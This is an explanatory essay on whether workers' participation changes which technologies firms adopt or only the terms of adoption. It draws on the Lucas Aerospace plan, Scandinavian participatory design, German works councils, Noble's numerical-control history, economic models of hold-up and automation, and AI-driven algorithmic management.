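# Workers' Say over New Technology: Lucas Aerospace, Scandinavian Participatory Design, Works Councils and AI

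## What it means for workers to have a say over technology

Workers participate in technological change when they are involved in decisions about the machines and software their employer introduces. Their involvement can range from a staff meeting about a new computer system to a legal right to delay it. Much of the evidence comes from three places: Britain, where shop stewards at the engineering firm Lucas Aerospace wrote their own plan for the company's future in the 1970s; Scandinavia, where unions ran research projects on computers from 1971; and Germany, where the law gives works councils a say over some kinds of equipment.

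These cases all raise the question of whether firms automated different things when employees had a say, or the same things on better terms for workers. If employee representation changes only the terms, it shares out the gains and losses from machines that managers and their suppliers have chosen. If it also changes the machines, two firms in the same trade could end up with quite different technology because one of them had to take its staff's views into account.

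Employers now face the question of workers' say again with AI. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, cite an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey in which 42 per cent of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU already used AI or algorithmic management. They add that public debate still focuses on how many jobs might disappear, although far more workers will stay in their jobs and see the work itself change.

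Automation means giving a machine or a program a task that a person did before. It need not eliminate a job, since most jobs consist of many tasks and a firm can automate only some of them. A trade union is an organisation that workers choose to join and that bargains with employers on its members' behalf. A shop steward is an employee elected by the union members in a workplace to represent them to management. A works council is separate from the union. Employees elect it, whether or not they belong to a union, and the law gives it rights against the employer. Germany's *Works Constitution Act* (2001) provides for councils in workplaces with five or more permanent employees and lets everyone aged 16 or over vote, except executives. Workforce voice means any channel through which employees influence a firm's decisions, including unions, shop stewards and works councils.

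### The ladder of rights

Researchers commonly rank forms of participation by intensity. ADAPT (2024), an Italian labour research association, ranks them from information and consultation up to codetermination. For technology, joint design and ownership are useful additions to this scale.

| Right | What it gives employees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The employer must tell their representatives about a plan | A bank gives staff representatives the documents for a program that ranks job applicants before recruiters start to use it |
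| Consultation | The employer must also hear them, and then decides alone | A hospital listens to nurses' objections to a new records system, explains why it disagrees, and installs it |
| Codetermination | The employer may not act until representatives agree or an arbitration body rules | A parcel depot leaves its new scanners switched off until the works council accepts the rules on speed data |
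| Joint design | Future users help to shape the system | Typesetters lay out newspaper pages on a cardboard mock-up while programmers watch and redraw the screen |
| Ownership | Employees decide as owners of the firm | Members of a bakery cooperative vote on whether to buy a packing robot |

EU law sets a minimum for informing and consulting workers. *Directive 2002/14/EC* (2002) defines information as the employer giving workers' representatives data so that they can learn about a matter and examine it. It defines consultation as exchanging views and establishing dialogue. A later article adds that representatives may meet the employer, give an opinion, and get a response with reasons. If a decision is likely to change the organisation of work substantially, the two sides must talk with a view to reaching agreement, but the directive doesn't require agreement before the employer goes ahead.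 It also leaves out small employers, because each country chooses whether to apply it to companies with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20.

Some rights are weaker still and entitle workers only to information. The law firm Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) cites the EU's AI Act, under which an employer must inform the works council before putting a high-risk AI system into use at work. Aloisi and De Stefano object that workers who hear about a system shortly before installation have no real influence over it, and they want collective bargaining to cover both its introduction and its design.

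Codetermination differs from consultation when the employer and the works council cannot agree. *German Works Council Constitution Act*, from Berlin's investor portal, the Business Location Center, explains to foreign companies that the employer can act only if the works council agrees, and that otherwise an arbitration board decides. "Veto" is therefore a slightly loose word for this right, because the council can stop the employer from acting alone but the board may rule against it. In Germany, "codetermination" also covers employee seats on company supervisory boards, as IAB-Forum, the magazine of a German labour research institute, points out. Here it means the workplace right unless the text mentions boards.

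Joint design fits the ladder less neatly. Its best-known form is participatory design, in which the future users of a system help design it. In *User Participation*, two Oslo computer scientists, Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), reviewed two decades of such work in Scandinavia and noted that actual influence and power varied from case to case. A nurse who spends months with programmers may settle every detail of a screen and still have no right to object if the hospital buys something else, while a works council with a strong legal right may never meet a programmer. The rungs are best read as different kinds of power, with the upper ones usually reaching further.

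### Four decisions in one warehouse

"Having a say over technology" can mean having a say in any of four decisions: whether to automate, which system the firm builds or buys, how it organises work around the system, and the terms of the change (jobs, pay, training and monitoring). A hypothetical warehouse shows how workers can have a say in some of these decisions but not others.

Suppose a few planners in this warehouse draw up the shift roster by hand, and team leaders tell the pickers, who fetch goods from the shelves, which orders to take next. The company is considering a system that forecasts each day's orders, writes the roster and sends each picker the next task on a handheld scanner. This would count as algorithmic management, which the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines as the use of software to automate, fully or partially, tasks that human managers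 traditionally carried out. Such systems have spread well beyond delivery apps. FEPS's *Algorithmic Management* (2024), a study from a European think tank, draws on interviews with 21 workers and union officials about such systems in Swedish warehouses, shops and transport firms where staff have ordinary employment contracts.

The company has more than two options when deciding whether to automate. It can leave everything to the planners, buy the system for the roster alone, or use it for both the roster and the allocation of tasks. If employees persuade the company to keep team leaders in charge of who does what, they have changed what it automates.

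The next decision is which system to use. Of two products that automate the roster, one may record each picker's speed and rank the staff every evening, while the other plans from team totals and lets people swap shifts by phone. Most warehouses will buy a finished product, so they can choose only from what vendors offer.

The software also leaves open some choices about how work is organised. Planners may keep the authority to overrule the roster, or they may lose their posts, leaving team leaders to pass on whatever appears on the screen. Pickers may rotate between zones or stay in one all day.

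The terms cover job guarantees, pay, training, notice of shift changes and limits on the use of scanner data in disciplinary cases. They also determine who loses out, and those people may have had no part in the talks. A promise that no current employee will be out of work protects the people employed when the system arrives, but the company can keep that promise and still drop its agency staff or stop hiring.

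A right over one decision can affect another. If the works council refuses to allow individual speed data, and the savings depended on that data, the company may lose interest in the purchase, so a dispute about terms can decide whether it automates. Once the company has signed with a vendor, the system has been chosen and little but the terms is left to negotiate. German law gives works councils stronger rights over some decisions than others. Under the Works Constitution Act, the council must be consulted on plans for new working procedures, including the use of AI, but it has codetermination rights over shift times and devices for monitoring staff.

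### Three cases

Lucas Aerospace made aircraft systems and equipment, and roughly half its output went to defence. McLoughlin (2017), in *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry*, puts the redundancies there between 1970 and 1975 at 5,000. Shop stewards from its sites formed a combine committee, an unofficial body that joins stewards from several unions and sites of one company. McLoughlin counts thirteen sites; the journal *International Socialism* gives seventeen, with 13,000 manual and staff workers. The committee had no legal rights, but it had its members' engineering knowledge and, for a while, the sympathy of the industry secretary, Tony Benn, who met 33 of them in November 1974. In January 1976 it launched an alternative plan, a business plan that employees draw up as a rival to management's. The plan had over 150 product ideas, according to *Lucas Plan*, an account by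 the archive MayDay Rooms. The dispute was mainly over which technology the factories would make, a choice that comes before any warehouse decides what to buy.

The Scandinavian projects began with a study of computer-based planning and control in factories, which the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, the country's largest union, ran from 1971 to 1973. Nygaard and Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, called it the first major research project in Norway that a union had conducted without the employers. Swedish and Danish projects followed, and then one for newspaper workers. These unions were strong, and their power came from bargaining. The Norwegian project led to technology agreements, which are collective agreements between union and employer on how new technology is introduced. According to *Participatory design* (2024), a review of the field, the project also produced proposals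 for better planning systems on the shop floor, changes in the organisation of work, and a textbook for union members. Participatory design grew out of these efforts, and *Participatory AI* (2025) now proposes to apply it to AI systems.

Germany's works councils are a permanent institution, so they can't be judged by a single episode. They represent employees in every kind of private business, from car plants to call centres, and their power is set by law. They use it to make works agreements, which are binding written contracts with the employer, on equipment that can monitor staff. This now includes much ordinary office software.

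### What would count as a changed outcome

Showing that employees changed a decision requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened without them. Nobody can observe that alternative directly, so researchers use proxies.

The most direct way to judge whether workers influenced a decision is to compare the outcome with the plan management wrote before the talks. In a warehouse, for example, that plan might be the investment proposal or the tender for the software. If the tender asked for individual speed tracking and the company, after talks with its staff, bought a system without it, the employees plausibly changed the choice of system. But the comparison can overstate or understate workers' influence. Managers who expect a fight may ask for more than they want, and their retreat to the real aim then looks like a concession. Managers who know their works council well may leave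 out anything it would reject, and the documents then do not show the council's influence.

The alternative is to compare firms that have workforce voice with similar firms that lack it, but similar firms are hard to find. German works councils are more common in large workplaces, which tend to buy more advanced machinery anyway, so a simple difference in robot numbers between workplaces with and without councils is weak evidence about the effect of councils. A convincing study needs firms that gained representation for a reason unrelated to their technology, such as a size threshold in the law.

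The OECD's *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management* reports a laboratory experiment with workers from three German manufacturing firms and a simulated algorithmic management system, which the researchers could alter to affect productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then consulted and agreed on a design that they judged would keep the productivity gains while improving the jobs. This is evidence that consultation can affect which system a firm would choose, but it is weaker evidence about real purchases, because the participants had no vendor, budget or deadline to deal with and the exercise assumed that there would be a system. The OECD wants larger trials in other sectors and countries before anyone relies on the result.

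A consultation procedure does not by itself give workers a say over technology. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about algorithmic management, and 63 per cent of firms claimed to consult workers. But *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, points out that these consultations mainly involved managers. A proposal that workers wrote but the company shelved did not change the outcome either, however good it was. Severance pay or a retraining scheme does count as a change, but in the terms on which technology is introduced and not necessarily in what the firm automates.

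Expectations about what such comparisons will show differ widely. The STEPS Centre's *Socially Useful Production* (2014), a history of the Lucas plan movement, treats technology as a matter of political choice, so that people with other interests could have built other machines. A related school of thought holds that managers tend to choose machines that deskill workers by taking knowledge and judgement out of their hands. Some economists expect a strong workforce voice to reduce investment because of hold-up, the risk that workers bargain away part of a machine's return once the firm has paid for it. Others think that voice mostly changes who gains, and that it may steer firms away from so-so automation, which displaces workers while raising productivity only slightly. Employers' lawyers at the German firm Luther complain that codetermination over software lets some works councils obstruct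 on principle. Bjerknes and Bratteteig, who come from the Scandinavian tradition, concluded that user participation may have strengthened workers' control over their own work but did little for democracy in working life as a whole.

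## The case that workers can change which machines are built

Some writers argue that workers could change the technology itself as well as the terms on which firms introduce it. They reason that engineers can usually design several alternative machines to solve the same production problem, that whoever chooses among them considers their own interests, and that firms would therefore build different machines if workers shared the decision.

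Mike Cooley, a design engineer who helped to write the Lucas Aerospace plan, argued in *Architect or Bee?* (1980) that workers can change which machines are built. The title comes from Karl Marx, who wrote that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because the architect imagines the building before putting it up. Cooley feared that computers would let a few people do the designing while everyone else only carried out their plans. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that people with power and a persuasive vision steer innovation, and that unions and other counterweights could steer it elsewhere, for instance away from "so-so automation", which replaces workers but raises productivity little.

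In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, explained why managers would prefer some machines to others. He argued that managers separate the planning of work from the doing of it. Knowledge then collects in offices, and the simpler tasks that remain are cheaper to staff and easier to control. *Alternative plans and revolutionary strategy* (Albury, 1979) summarizes Braverman as arguing that, because firms develop new technology for profit, it does not raise the general level of skill, contrary to common belief. Braverman described a tendency across whole industries, and the historian David Noble looked for it in one technology, the automatic machine tool.

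### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal to shape. Until the 1940s a machinist steered them with cranks and levers and judged the cut by eye, ear and touch. Large factories had machines that repeated a single operation, but most machine shops made small batches of many different parts, so they could automate only with machines whose instructions were easy to change. Noble (1979), in *Social choice in machine design*, compared two ways of preparing those instructions and gave a fuller history in *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984).

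In one method, record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while a recorder stored the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Replaying the tape drove the motors through the same movements, and the machine cut a copy. Noble compares this to the later kind of player piano, whose paper rolls reproduced a pianist's performance. In 1947, two engineers at General Electric in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated a system that reproduced movements to a thousandth of an inch. They expected that a shop would eventually be able to erase mistakes from the tape, cut out the machinist's pauses to measure, and replay the tape faster.

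The other method was numerical control. A programmer uses the blueprint to describe the part mathematically, works out the path of the cutting tool along as many as five axes, and breaks that path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions on a tape. Nobody needs to make the part by hand first. John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working numerically controlled milling machine in 1952.

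Record-playback needed a machinist for each new part, so programming would probably have stayed on the shop floor. Numerical control let managers move it to an office. A 1968 British survey, which Noble cites, found six record-playback machines in use, and the machinists using them had kept their usual pay scale and control of the whole job.

Record-playback would still have taken work from machinists. General Electric's engineers promoted it as a way for a few outstanding machinists to supply recordings for many machines, which lower-paid operators would look after. The engineers behind both systems had already decided to automate, so the remaining choice was which system to build.

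### Why numerical control won

Noble attributes much of the outcome to the Air Force. It spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and paid to buy, install and maintain more than 100 machines in its suppliers' factories. It also pressed the industry to adopt APT, a programming language that could describe very complex parts but needed large computers and mathematically trained programmers. Big aircraft firms could pass these costs on to the government, while small shops could not. Record-playback would have suited the small shops, but General Electric showed it to machine builders and aircraft companies, which had little interest in selling it to small shops.

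Noble also thinks managers wanted control over their machinists. General Electric began its project soon after the strike of 1946, in which machinists played a leading part, and the engineers didn't tell the union about it. One visitor to a demonstration asked for a machine that would do "what we say, not what we do". An engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in control of speeds and output, while numerical control gave that control to management.

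The usual engineering explanation leaves out labour. According to *Numerical Control Programming*, a university teaching page, jet engines made combat aircraft faster, the greater stresses required more complicated structural parts, and those parts required a new way of cutting metal. Noble accepts much of this. He writes that record-playback could not make the four- and five-axis cuts the Air Force wanted, and that numerical control promised larger savings on templates and on the fixtures that hold a part in place. General Electric's record-playback system also compounded errors, because its motors introduced some inaccuracy in recording and more in playback.

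Noble replies that a machinist could do more than 90 per cent of metalworking jobs by hand, so record-playback could have served most of the trade while numerical control served the aircraft makers. He adds that cost can't explain why numerical control won, because the Air Force was paying. This is a good argument that record-playback was workable, but a weaker one about why it disappeared, since a subsidy of that size might have crowded out a rival even if no manager had cared about controlling machinists. Noble says he stresses control partly because other histories leave it out.

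Two other pieces of evidence bear on the motive. Hamilton's (1997) doctoral thesis on British automation describes four numerical control projects of the 1950s whose backers gave up when the expected market failed to appear. This suggests that government purchasing did more than employers' wishes to sustain the technology in its first decade. Noble also notes in passing that record-playback long remained the dominant way of programming industrial robots. Employers who bought robots presumably wanted control too, yet they used a method that relied on a worker's movements.

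This history does not directly test the third premise, that workers with a share in the decision would have built something else. The machinists did not know about record-playback, so they could not ask for it. When numerical control reached them, their unions fought mostly over pay rates.

### On the shop floor

Numerical control removed less skill from the work than its promoters had hoped. Cutting tools wear down, castings vary, and early programs contained mistakes, so an operator who only pressed buttons produced scrap. Operators could also slow the machine with a dial, and in many shops Noble saw the dials set at 70 or 80 per cent of the programmed speed. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130 per cent. Others locked the dials, but then operators couldn't make the adjustments needed for good parts. Noble criticises Braverman for treating what managers intended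 as what happened.

Pay and grading depended heavily on bargaining. At its aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, General Electric graded operators of numerically controlled lathes below machinists who did the same work on ordinary lathes. The union won the higher grade after a 28-day strike in 1965. When the union's researcher compared other plants, pay rates seemed to depend on the strength of the local union, not on the machine. Adler (2004), in *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production*, argues more broadly that collective action can create jobs that need more skill and force managers to upgrade existing ones.

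Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Automation After the Assembly Line*, found that American industries more exposed to computerised machine tools gained jobs for college graduates and lost them for less-educated workers. This fits Braverman's account of knowledge moving into offices, but it would also fit a technology that simply needed more programmers.

Small firms often organised the work differently. In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a tooling company in Michigan, objected that Noble had generalised from aerospace. Kuttner had never seen a shop adopt numerical control successfully without an experienced machinist in charge of it, including planning the cuts. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, doubted Kuttner's claim that small shops owned most of the machines. A 1983 survey found 60 per cent of the machines in plants with more than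 100 employees, although the smallest plants were increasing their share. But Fallows agreed that Noble had overstated how much numerical control necessarily deskills workers. If Kuttner was right about small shops, their owners kept skilled work on the shop floor because it was profitable, without any union or law requiring it.

### General Electric's trial of operator control

The Lynn plant also tested giving operators more authority over the same machines. By 1968 its numerically controlled lathes had the plant's highest scrap rate and lowest productivity. A team of managers concluded that the operators had lost interest because the company treated them as button-pushers. Noble writes that the company began the Pilot Program that autumn with seven lathes and 21 operators on three shifts. The operators had no foreman, took their lunch when they liked and earned a 10 per cent bonus. The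 company was vague about what they could decide, and told the union that the experiment was meant to find that out.

The operators helped correct program tapes, repaired fixtures and inspected parts. From June 1970 they also handled scheduling and most of the paperwork, and they could refuse poor parts from the department that made the rough cuts. Noble reports that output and machine use rose at once and losses fell. In 1971 the company extended the program to about 60 people.

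It is uncertain whether the program saved money, because nobody had recorded reliable figures at the start. The union asked for them, and the company replied that they were not available. The program's own manager calculated a net saving of $190,000 for 1970, while another manager later put the cost at $800,000 a year. A General Motors executive who visited in 1972 reported less scrap and better use of equipment, but said managers couldn't prove a saving without a baseline. General Electric told the union that year that it saw no improvement in machine use. It was still measuring the share of time the tape controlled the machine, which the union considered a useless measure of the new arrangement.

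Head office had other worries, and in 1971 a corporate manager asked about "the long-range implications for delegating management responsibilities to hourly employees", especially in a plant with a union. Operators in neighbouring departments and union branches at other plants wanted to join. In 1974 the company brought back the foremen and fixed lunch breaks. It ended the program the following April and phased out the bonus by 1979.

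Noble concludes that the company gave up a productive arrangement to keep its authority. The memo and the timing support him, but because the figures are missing, the program may also have been costly. Either way, operators gained a say over how the company organised work around lathes it had already bought, but not over the choice of machine. They never got the programming training that would have taken them further.

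The state-owned weapons plant in Kongsberg, Norway, went further. It had about as many employees as Lynn and the same types of computer-controlled machine, and Noble found in 1978 that its operators routinely edited the programs. They changed the order of cuts, and sometimes a program's whole structure, and saved the corrected tape for later use. At Lynn, managers often locked the controls so that only programmers and supervisors could edit. Noble says Kongsberg was unusual even in Norway. He names several causes, including the power of the metalworkers' union and Norwegian labour law, but gives most weight to the local branch's seven years in the union's own project on computers, which began in 1971. The comparison suggests that a strong union that had studied the technology could change who used a machine's programming functions without changing the machine.

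### Lathes designed around the operator

Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer in Manchester, wanted to change the design as well. In a 1981 essay he described an almost fully automatic electric lamp factory where, every four and a half seconds, a woman used tweezers to pick up a short piece of aluminium wire and place it inside a coil. The designers had automated everything they could and left people the rest. Rosenbrock argued that engineers would never waste an expensive machine's abilities like this, and that they should begin with what a skilled person can do and build tools to extend it.

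His team of engineers and social scientists tried this on a computer-controlled lathe in the early 1980s, a project he described in *Designing Human-Centred Technology* (1989). The operator still did the programming, working at the machine. He chose how to cut the part, and the computer did the calculations and suggested speeds that he could change. Once he was satisfied with the program, the lathe could produce the rest of the batch automatically. As with record-playback, the instructions came from the machinist, but the computer gave him far more help.

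The European Community's ESPRIT research programme then paid for a larger project on human-centred manufacturing, which began in 1986. Cooley, by then at the Greater London Enterprise Board, was one of its organisers. Danish partners worked on a design tool that behaved like a sketch pad, German partners on software for planning production, and British partners on a group of machines for turning metal parts. They built prototypes and tried some of the equipment in factories, but it did not become a product line that sold in large numbers. The project showed that engineers could build such systems, but it gave firms little reason to buy them instead of the standard machines already on sale.

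Programming at the machine did spread in another form, through the controls that suppliers put on ordinary machine tools. *Shop Floor Oriented Programming* (Brödner 1996) describes a joint project with the German machine tool industry to develop this kind of programming. *NC-Entwicklung als gesellschaftlicher Prozess*, Hirsch-Kreinsen's study of numerical control as a social process, distinguishes an American pattern of development from a German one. Machines that leave programming to skilled workers were therefore commercially possible, at least in a country with many skilled machinists to operate them. It is harder to say how much workers' influence contributed to their spread, since German firms could also save time by programming small batches at the machine.

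### Participation without ownership

Some socialists accepted that technology reflects power but rejected participation as a remedy. In the 1977 article *Cycles of Control*, the sociologist Harvie Ramsay traced participation schemes in Britain over about a century and found that employers adopted them when organised labour threatened their authority and let them lapse when the threat receded. On this view, participation mostly serves to bring workers round to management's aims.

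Albury made a similar argument against alternative plans like the one at Lucas Aerospace. He thought they confused what a firm makes with who controls it, and that a workforce too weak to win a pay claim could hardly force a change of products. He also thought they favoured scientists and technicians over manual and clerical staff. At the sewing-machine maker Singer, which had few technical employees, management consultants helped draw up the "workers' plan". He warned that managers could treat such plans as glorified suggestion boxes, and that real choices about technology would have to wait for a socialist society.

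Noble partly agrees. In the 2011 preface to his book, he writes that lasting alternative designs first require a large shift in power and cannot bring one about. But Albury's position allows for little difference between capitalist firms, and Kongsberg and Lynn used similar machines in very different ways.

The evidence from Lynn supports both sides. Several operators suspected from the start that the company only wanted their knowledge, and when the foremen returned, managers tried to keep the operators' additional duties while taking away their freedom to organise them. Yet head office would hardly have worried about the program spreading if it had served only management's aims. The agreement that ended the program put every operator back on the 1965 pay grade and did not specify which of the new duties they still had to perform.

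## Two economic views: voice deters investment, or changes who gains

General Electric's head office worried about what operators would do with authority. Economists who expect workforce voice to deter investment similarly worry about the financial consequences of giving workers power. Those who think voice mostly changes who gains also think it can lead a firm to choose better machines.

### Hold-up

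Suppose a firm plans to buy a press that stamps the doors of one car model. Before it signs, it can still spend the money on something else, but once the press is installed, nobody else wants it. If the operators then threaten to stop work unless they get a raise, the firm must either pay them or leave the press idle. The purchase price no longer affects that choice, so the workers can claim a share of everything the press earns, although the firm alone paid for it. A firm that foresees this hold-up will buy less equipment.

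Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, compared firms with and without binding wage contracts. The firm and the union reach a Nash bargain, in which each gets what it would have had without a deal, plus a set share of the extra value the deal creates. Without a binding contract, the firm invests less if the union has any power, because the firm behaves as though capital cost more than its price.

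A simplified calculation shows why. Let P be the price of a machine, S the amount the firm could resell it for, and b the workers' share of the extra value. The machine's return is what it earns after ordinary wages and running costs. If talks fail, the firm can still get S, so the two sides divide only the return minus S. The firm recovers its money only if

return > (P − b × S) / (1 − b)

If a machine costs 100 and workers take 20 per cent of its return above resale value, a machine with no resale value must return 125 for the firm to break even. If the firm could resell it for 50, it must return 112.5. If the firm could resell it for the full 100, it need only return 100, and hold-up disappears.

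Grout also found that more power can leave the union worse off. Beyond a critical level of power, the union loses more from the firm's reduced investment than it gains from a larger share of what remains.

The argument that voice deters investment assumes equipment that has features specific to one firm and that workers can refuse to operate, as Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2020) point out in *Robots and Worker Voice*. A standard lathe doesn't meet the first condition, because the firm can easily resell it. A robot that runs all night with one technician nearby hardly meets the second, because most workers have little to do with running it. A warehouse that rents its roster software by the month would risk only what it spent on adapting the software to its own shifts.

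### Delay

Talks also take time. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2018), in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, note that German managers may have to convince the works council as well as inform it, so a technology can reach the workplace long after management has decided to invest. If a machine would earn 40 more than it costs, and competitors' progress reduces that gain by 5 each month, eight months of talks would eliminate the gain. Unlike hold-up, delay affects even machines that the firm could easily resell, and an agreement on pay does not shorten the delay.

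Freeman and Lazear (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*, compared the choice to the last 30 seconds of an American football game. The players can huddle to agree on a pass, which leaves time for one attempt, or skip the huddle and make several attempts with less idea of what their teammates will do. If they have time for two hurried attempts, each with a 29 per cent chance of success, at least one will succeed 49.6 per cent of the time. A huddle is therefore worthwhile if it raises a single attempt's chance of success to 50 per cent.

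Consultation can therefore be worthwhile even if it halves the number of things a firm has time to try. But it is a waste of time if managers and workers already know the same things, or if sharing what they know would not affect the result. Nearly every manager in the interviews that Freeman and Lazear drew on named delay as a major drawback of consultation.

### Strong labour as a reason to automate

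Hold-up can increase investment in machines that replace workers. Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, models firms that can produce either with workers and ordinary equipment or with robots alone. Stronger workers can claim part of the return on the ordinary equipment, which makes the first method less attractive, so firms buy more robots and less of everything else. Presidente's example is the car industry, which tends to have many robots but relatively little capital per worker overall in countries with high union membership.

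Higher wages can have the same effect without any hold-up. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) explain in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* that a wage increase makes machines cheaper relative to people, but also reduces the firm's output and therefore its need for both. If the first effect is larger, the firm automates faster.

Job protection may matter too. In the model in Fornino and Manera's *Automation and the Future of Work* (2022), firms keep some workers who cost more than robots, because they can hire and dismiss people quickly when demand changes, while adjusting the number of machines is expensive. Belloc and colleagues infer that workers lose this advantage over robots if employee representatives insist on permanent contracts. Employers may also automate to weaken an organised workforce, which is close to Noble's account of numerical control.

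Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that this kind of automation is often wasteful. They define a rent as the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose a firm pays someone 30 an hour for a task, and the same person would earn 20 and produce output worth 20 in another job. A machine can do the task for 25 an hour. The firm saves 5 an hour by using the machine, but the economy uses a machine that costs 25 to free labour worth only 20 elsewhere.

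They estimate that between 1980 and 2016 automation moved American workers out of jobs that paid about 35 per cent more than their alternatives, and that the resulting waste offset 60 to 90 per cent of the productivity gains from automation. The estimate covers rents from every source, including licensing rules and employers who pay well to motivate staff, so it does not measure the effect of unions. They also note that the waste does not arise when workers and firms bargain efficiently over employment as well as wages. On this argument, workers are most at risk when they can raise pay but have no say over whether the firm automates.

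### Information, trust and training

Freeman and Lazear also explain how a works council can increase a firm's earnings. In their model, workers can work at a normal or a fast pace, and in bad times the firm will close unless they speed up. They would speed up to save their jobs, but they cannot tell whether times are really bad, and management has a reason to say they are either way.

Suppose workers value a normal pace at 10, a fast pace at 7 and losing the job at 2. If they must choose one pace for good and bad times alike, they will insist on the normal pace whenever the chance of good times is above (7 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 62.5 per cent. In a firm that does well 80 per cent of the time, they will refuse to speed up, and the firm will close when bad times come. A council that can check the accounts prevents this, because workers can believe its reports of trouble. A plant that must buy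 new machinery or shut faces much the same problem.

Managers don't always disclose the firm's finances voluntarily. If they do so in bad years, workers will conclude that every other year is good, and the firm will lose the chance to get faster work in the good years.

Workers also have information that managers need. An operator may know that metal castings vary too much for a robot to grip, but will keep quiet if the company might use that knowledge to cut jobs. Freeman and Lazear argue that workers will be more open if they have some control over how the firm uses what they tell it. The operators at Lynn, who suspected that General Electric wanted only their knowledge, had no such control.

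Training also depends on trust. Some skills, such as knowing how to fix a particular production line, are useful only in one firm, and a worker who expects to lose the job soon has little reason to learn them. Freeman and Lazear expect that when codetermination makes jobs more secure, workers will be more willing to learn these skills and to make concessions that help the firm invest.

Freeman and Lazear argue that firms may not set up councils voluntarily, even useful ones, because a council's power affects how the firm's gains are divided as well as their size. Up to a point, giving a council more power increases the total gains, because decisions improve. Beyond that point the total falls, because management loses too much control. The workers' share rises all the way, so a firm would give the council less power than the level that maximizes the total, and workers would give it more.

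American employers set up councils in the 1920s that covered about 10 per cent of the workforce in manufacturing, mining, transport and utilities, and most firms later abandoned them. Ramsay attributed such cycles to the rise and fall of labour's threat to employers. In Freeman and Lazear's model, a firm may also give up an arrangement that raises output if its share is too small, which might explain General Electric's decision at Lynn. Their argument is mainly theoretical, and in 1995 they knew of no statistical study showing that the information passing through councils raised the joint gain.

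### Losses that the firm does not count

A firm that automates usually compares the cost of the machine with the money it will save. It does not count the wages that displaced workers lose while they look for new jobs, or the lower pay they may have to accept. If the savings are small, these losses can exceed them.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, explain how so-so automation can reduce the demand for labour. Automation takes tasks away from workers, but it also makes production cheaper, which increases output and the demand for labour in the remaining tasks. So-so automation saves too little to make up for the lost tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo give the example of automated customer service, which replaced human staff and which most people consider poor. The savings are smallest where workers had low wages and were already good at the job.

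*Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) connects this idea to works councils. If a council can make dismissals slow or expensive, the firm has to count part of the displaced workers' losses when it decides whether to invest, because it might have to pay severance, retrain them or keep them on in other jobs. Barely profitable projects then stop being worthwhile, and the firm goes ahead with the more profitable ones.

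A firm can still avoid most of these costs by waiting for employees to retire and then buying the machine instead of hiring replacements, since the council does not bargain for people who might have been hired.

### Two machines

A small example shows how the two views differ. Machines A and B each cost 100, and each would cost displaced workers 20 in lost earnings. A returns 108 and B returns 140. A firm that considered only itself would buy both. When the workers' lost earnings are included, A produces a net loss of 12 and B a net gain of 20.

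| Arrangement | Firm's gain from A | Firm's gain from B | What the firm buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers have no say | 8 | 40 | Both |
| The firm bears half of the displaced workers' losses | −2 | 30 | B |
| Workers take 40% of the return after the purchase | −35.2 | −16 | Neither |
| The two sides agree beforehand to cover the losses and split the rest 60:40 | No deal possible | 12 | B |

When the firm bears half the losses, it drops the machine that does more harm than good and still buys B. It would also buy a machine that returned 115, although the firm and the workers would together lose 5. To reject every machine that causes a combined loss, the firm would have to bear all the losses. If severance and delays cost it more than 40, it would reject B too.

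When workers take 40 per cent after the purchase, the firm keeps only 84 of B's return, which does not cover the price. It therefore does not buy B, and the workers gain nothing from it. As Grout's result implies, they would have done better with less power, since the firm would still have bought B if they had taken 28 per cent. Even at 40 per cent, the firm would buy B if it could resell it for 50, because the two sides would then divide only the other 90 and the firm would end up with 104.

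An agreement before the purchase removes the problem if it divides only what remains after the firm has recovered the price of the machine. If it gave workers 40 per cent of the whole return, the firm would again be left with 84. With B, the firm takes back its 100, the displaced workers receive 20, and the other workers get 8 of the remaining 20, leaving the firm with 12. With A, only 8 remains after the firm has recovered the price, which is too little to compensate the displaced workers.

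Freeman and Lazear make the same point about councils in general, arguing that if an outside party fixed each side's share of the gain in advance, both sides would want the largest possible gain. They doubt that anyone can completely separate a council's power from its share, because a council with more power can usually demand a larger share. Industry-wide wage agreements come close, since they settle most of the pay before any single firm buys a machine. But German managers described councils that traded their say over matters such as holiday dates for pay above the industry agreement.

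The agreement has to bind the firm as well. Workers will have little reason to sign if the firm can dismiss them once they have taught the new system to everyone else. They also need to see the accounts, because a firm that has promised to share the gain has an incentive to understate it.

### What each view predicts

The table sets out what should happen in workplaces with employee representation, compared with similar workplaces without it.

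| Outcome | Hold-up and delay | Higher wages and rigid jobs | Shared gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | Fewer, especially those that are hard to resell | More that replace workers | About the same, without the weakest projects |
| Quality of machines | Less spending on specialised equipment | More machines that are only slightly better than people | Better on average |
| Training | No particular reason for more | Less, as the firm relies on fewer workers | More |
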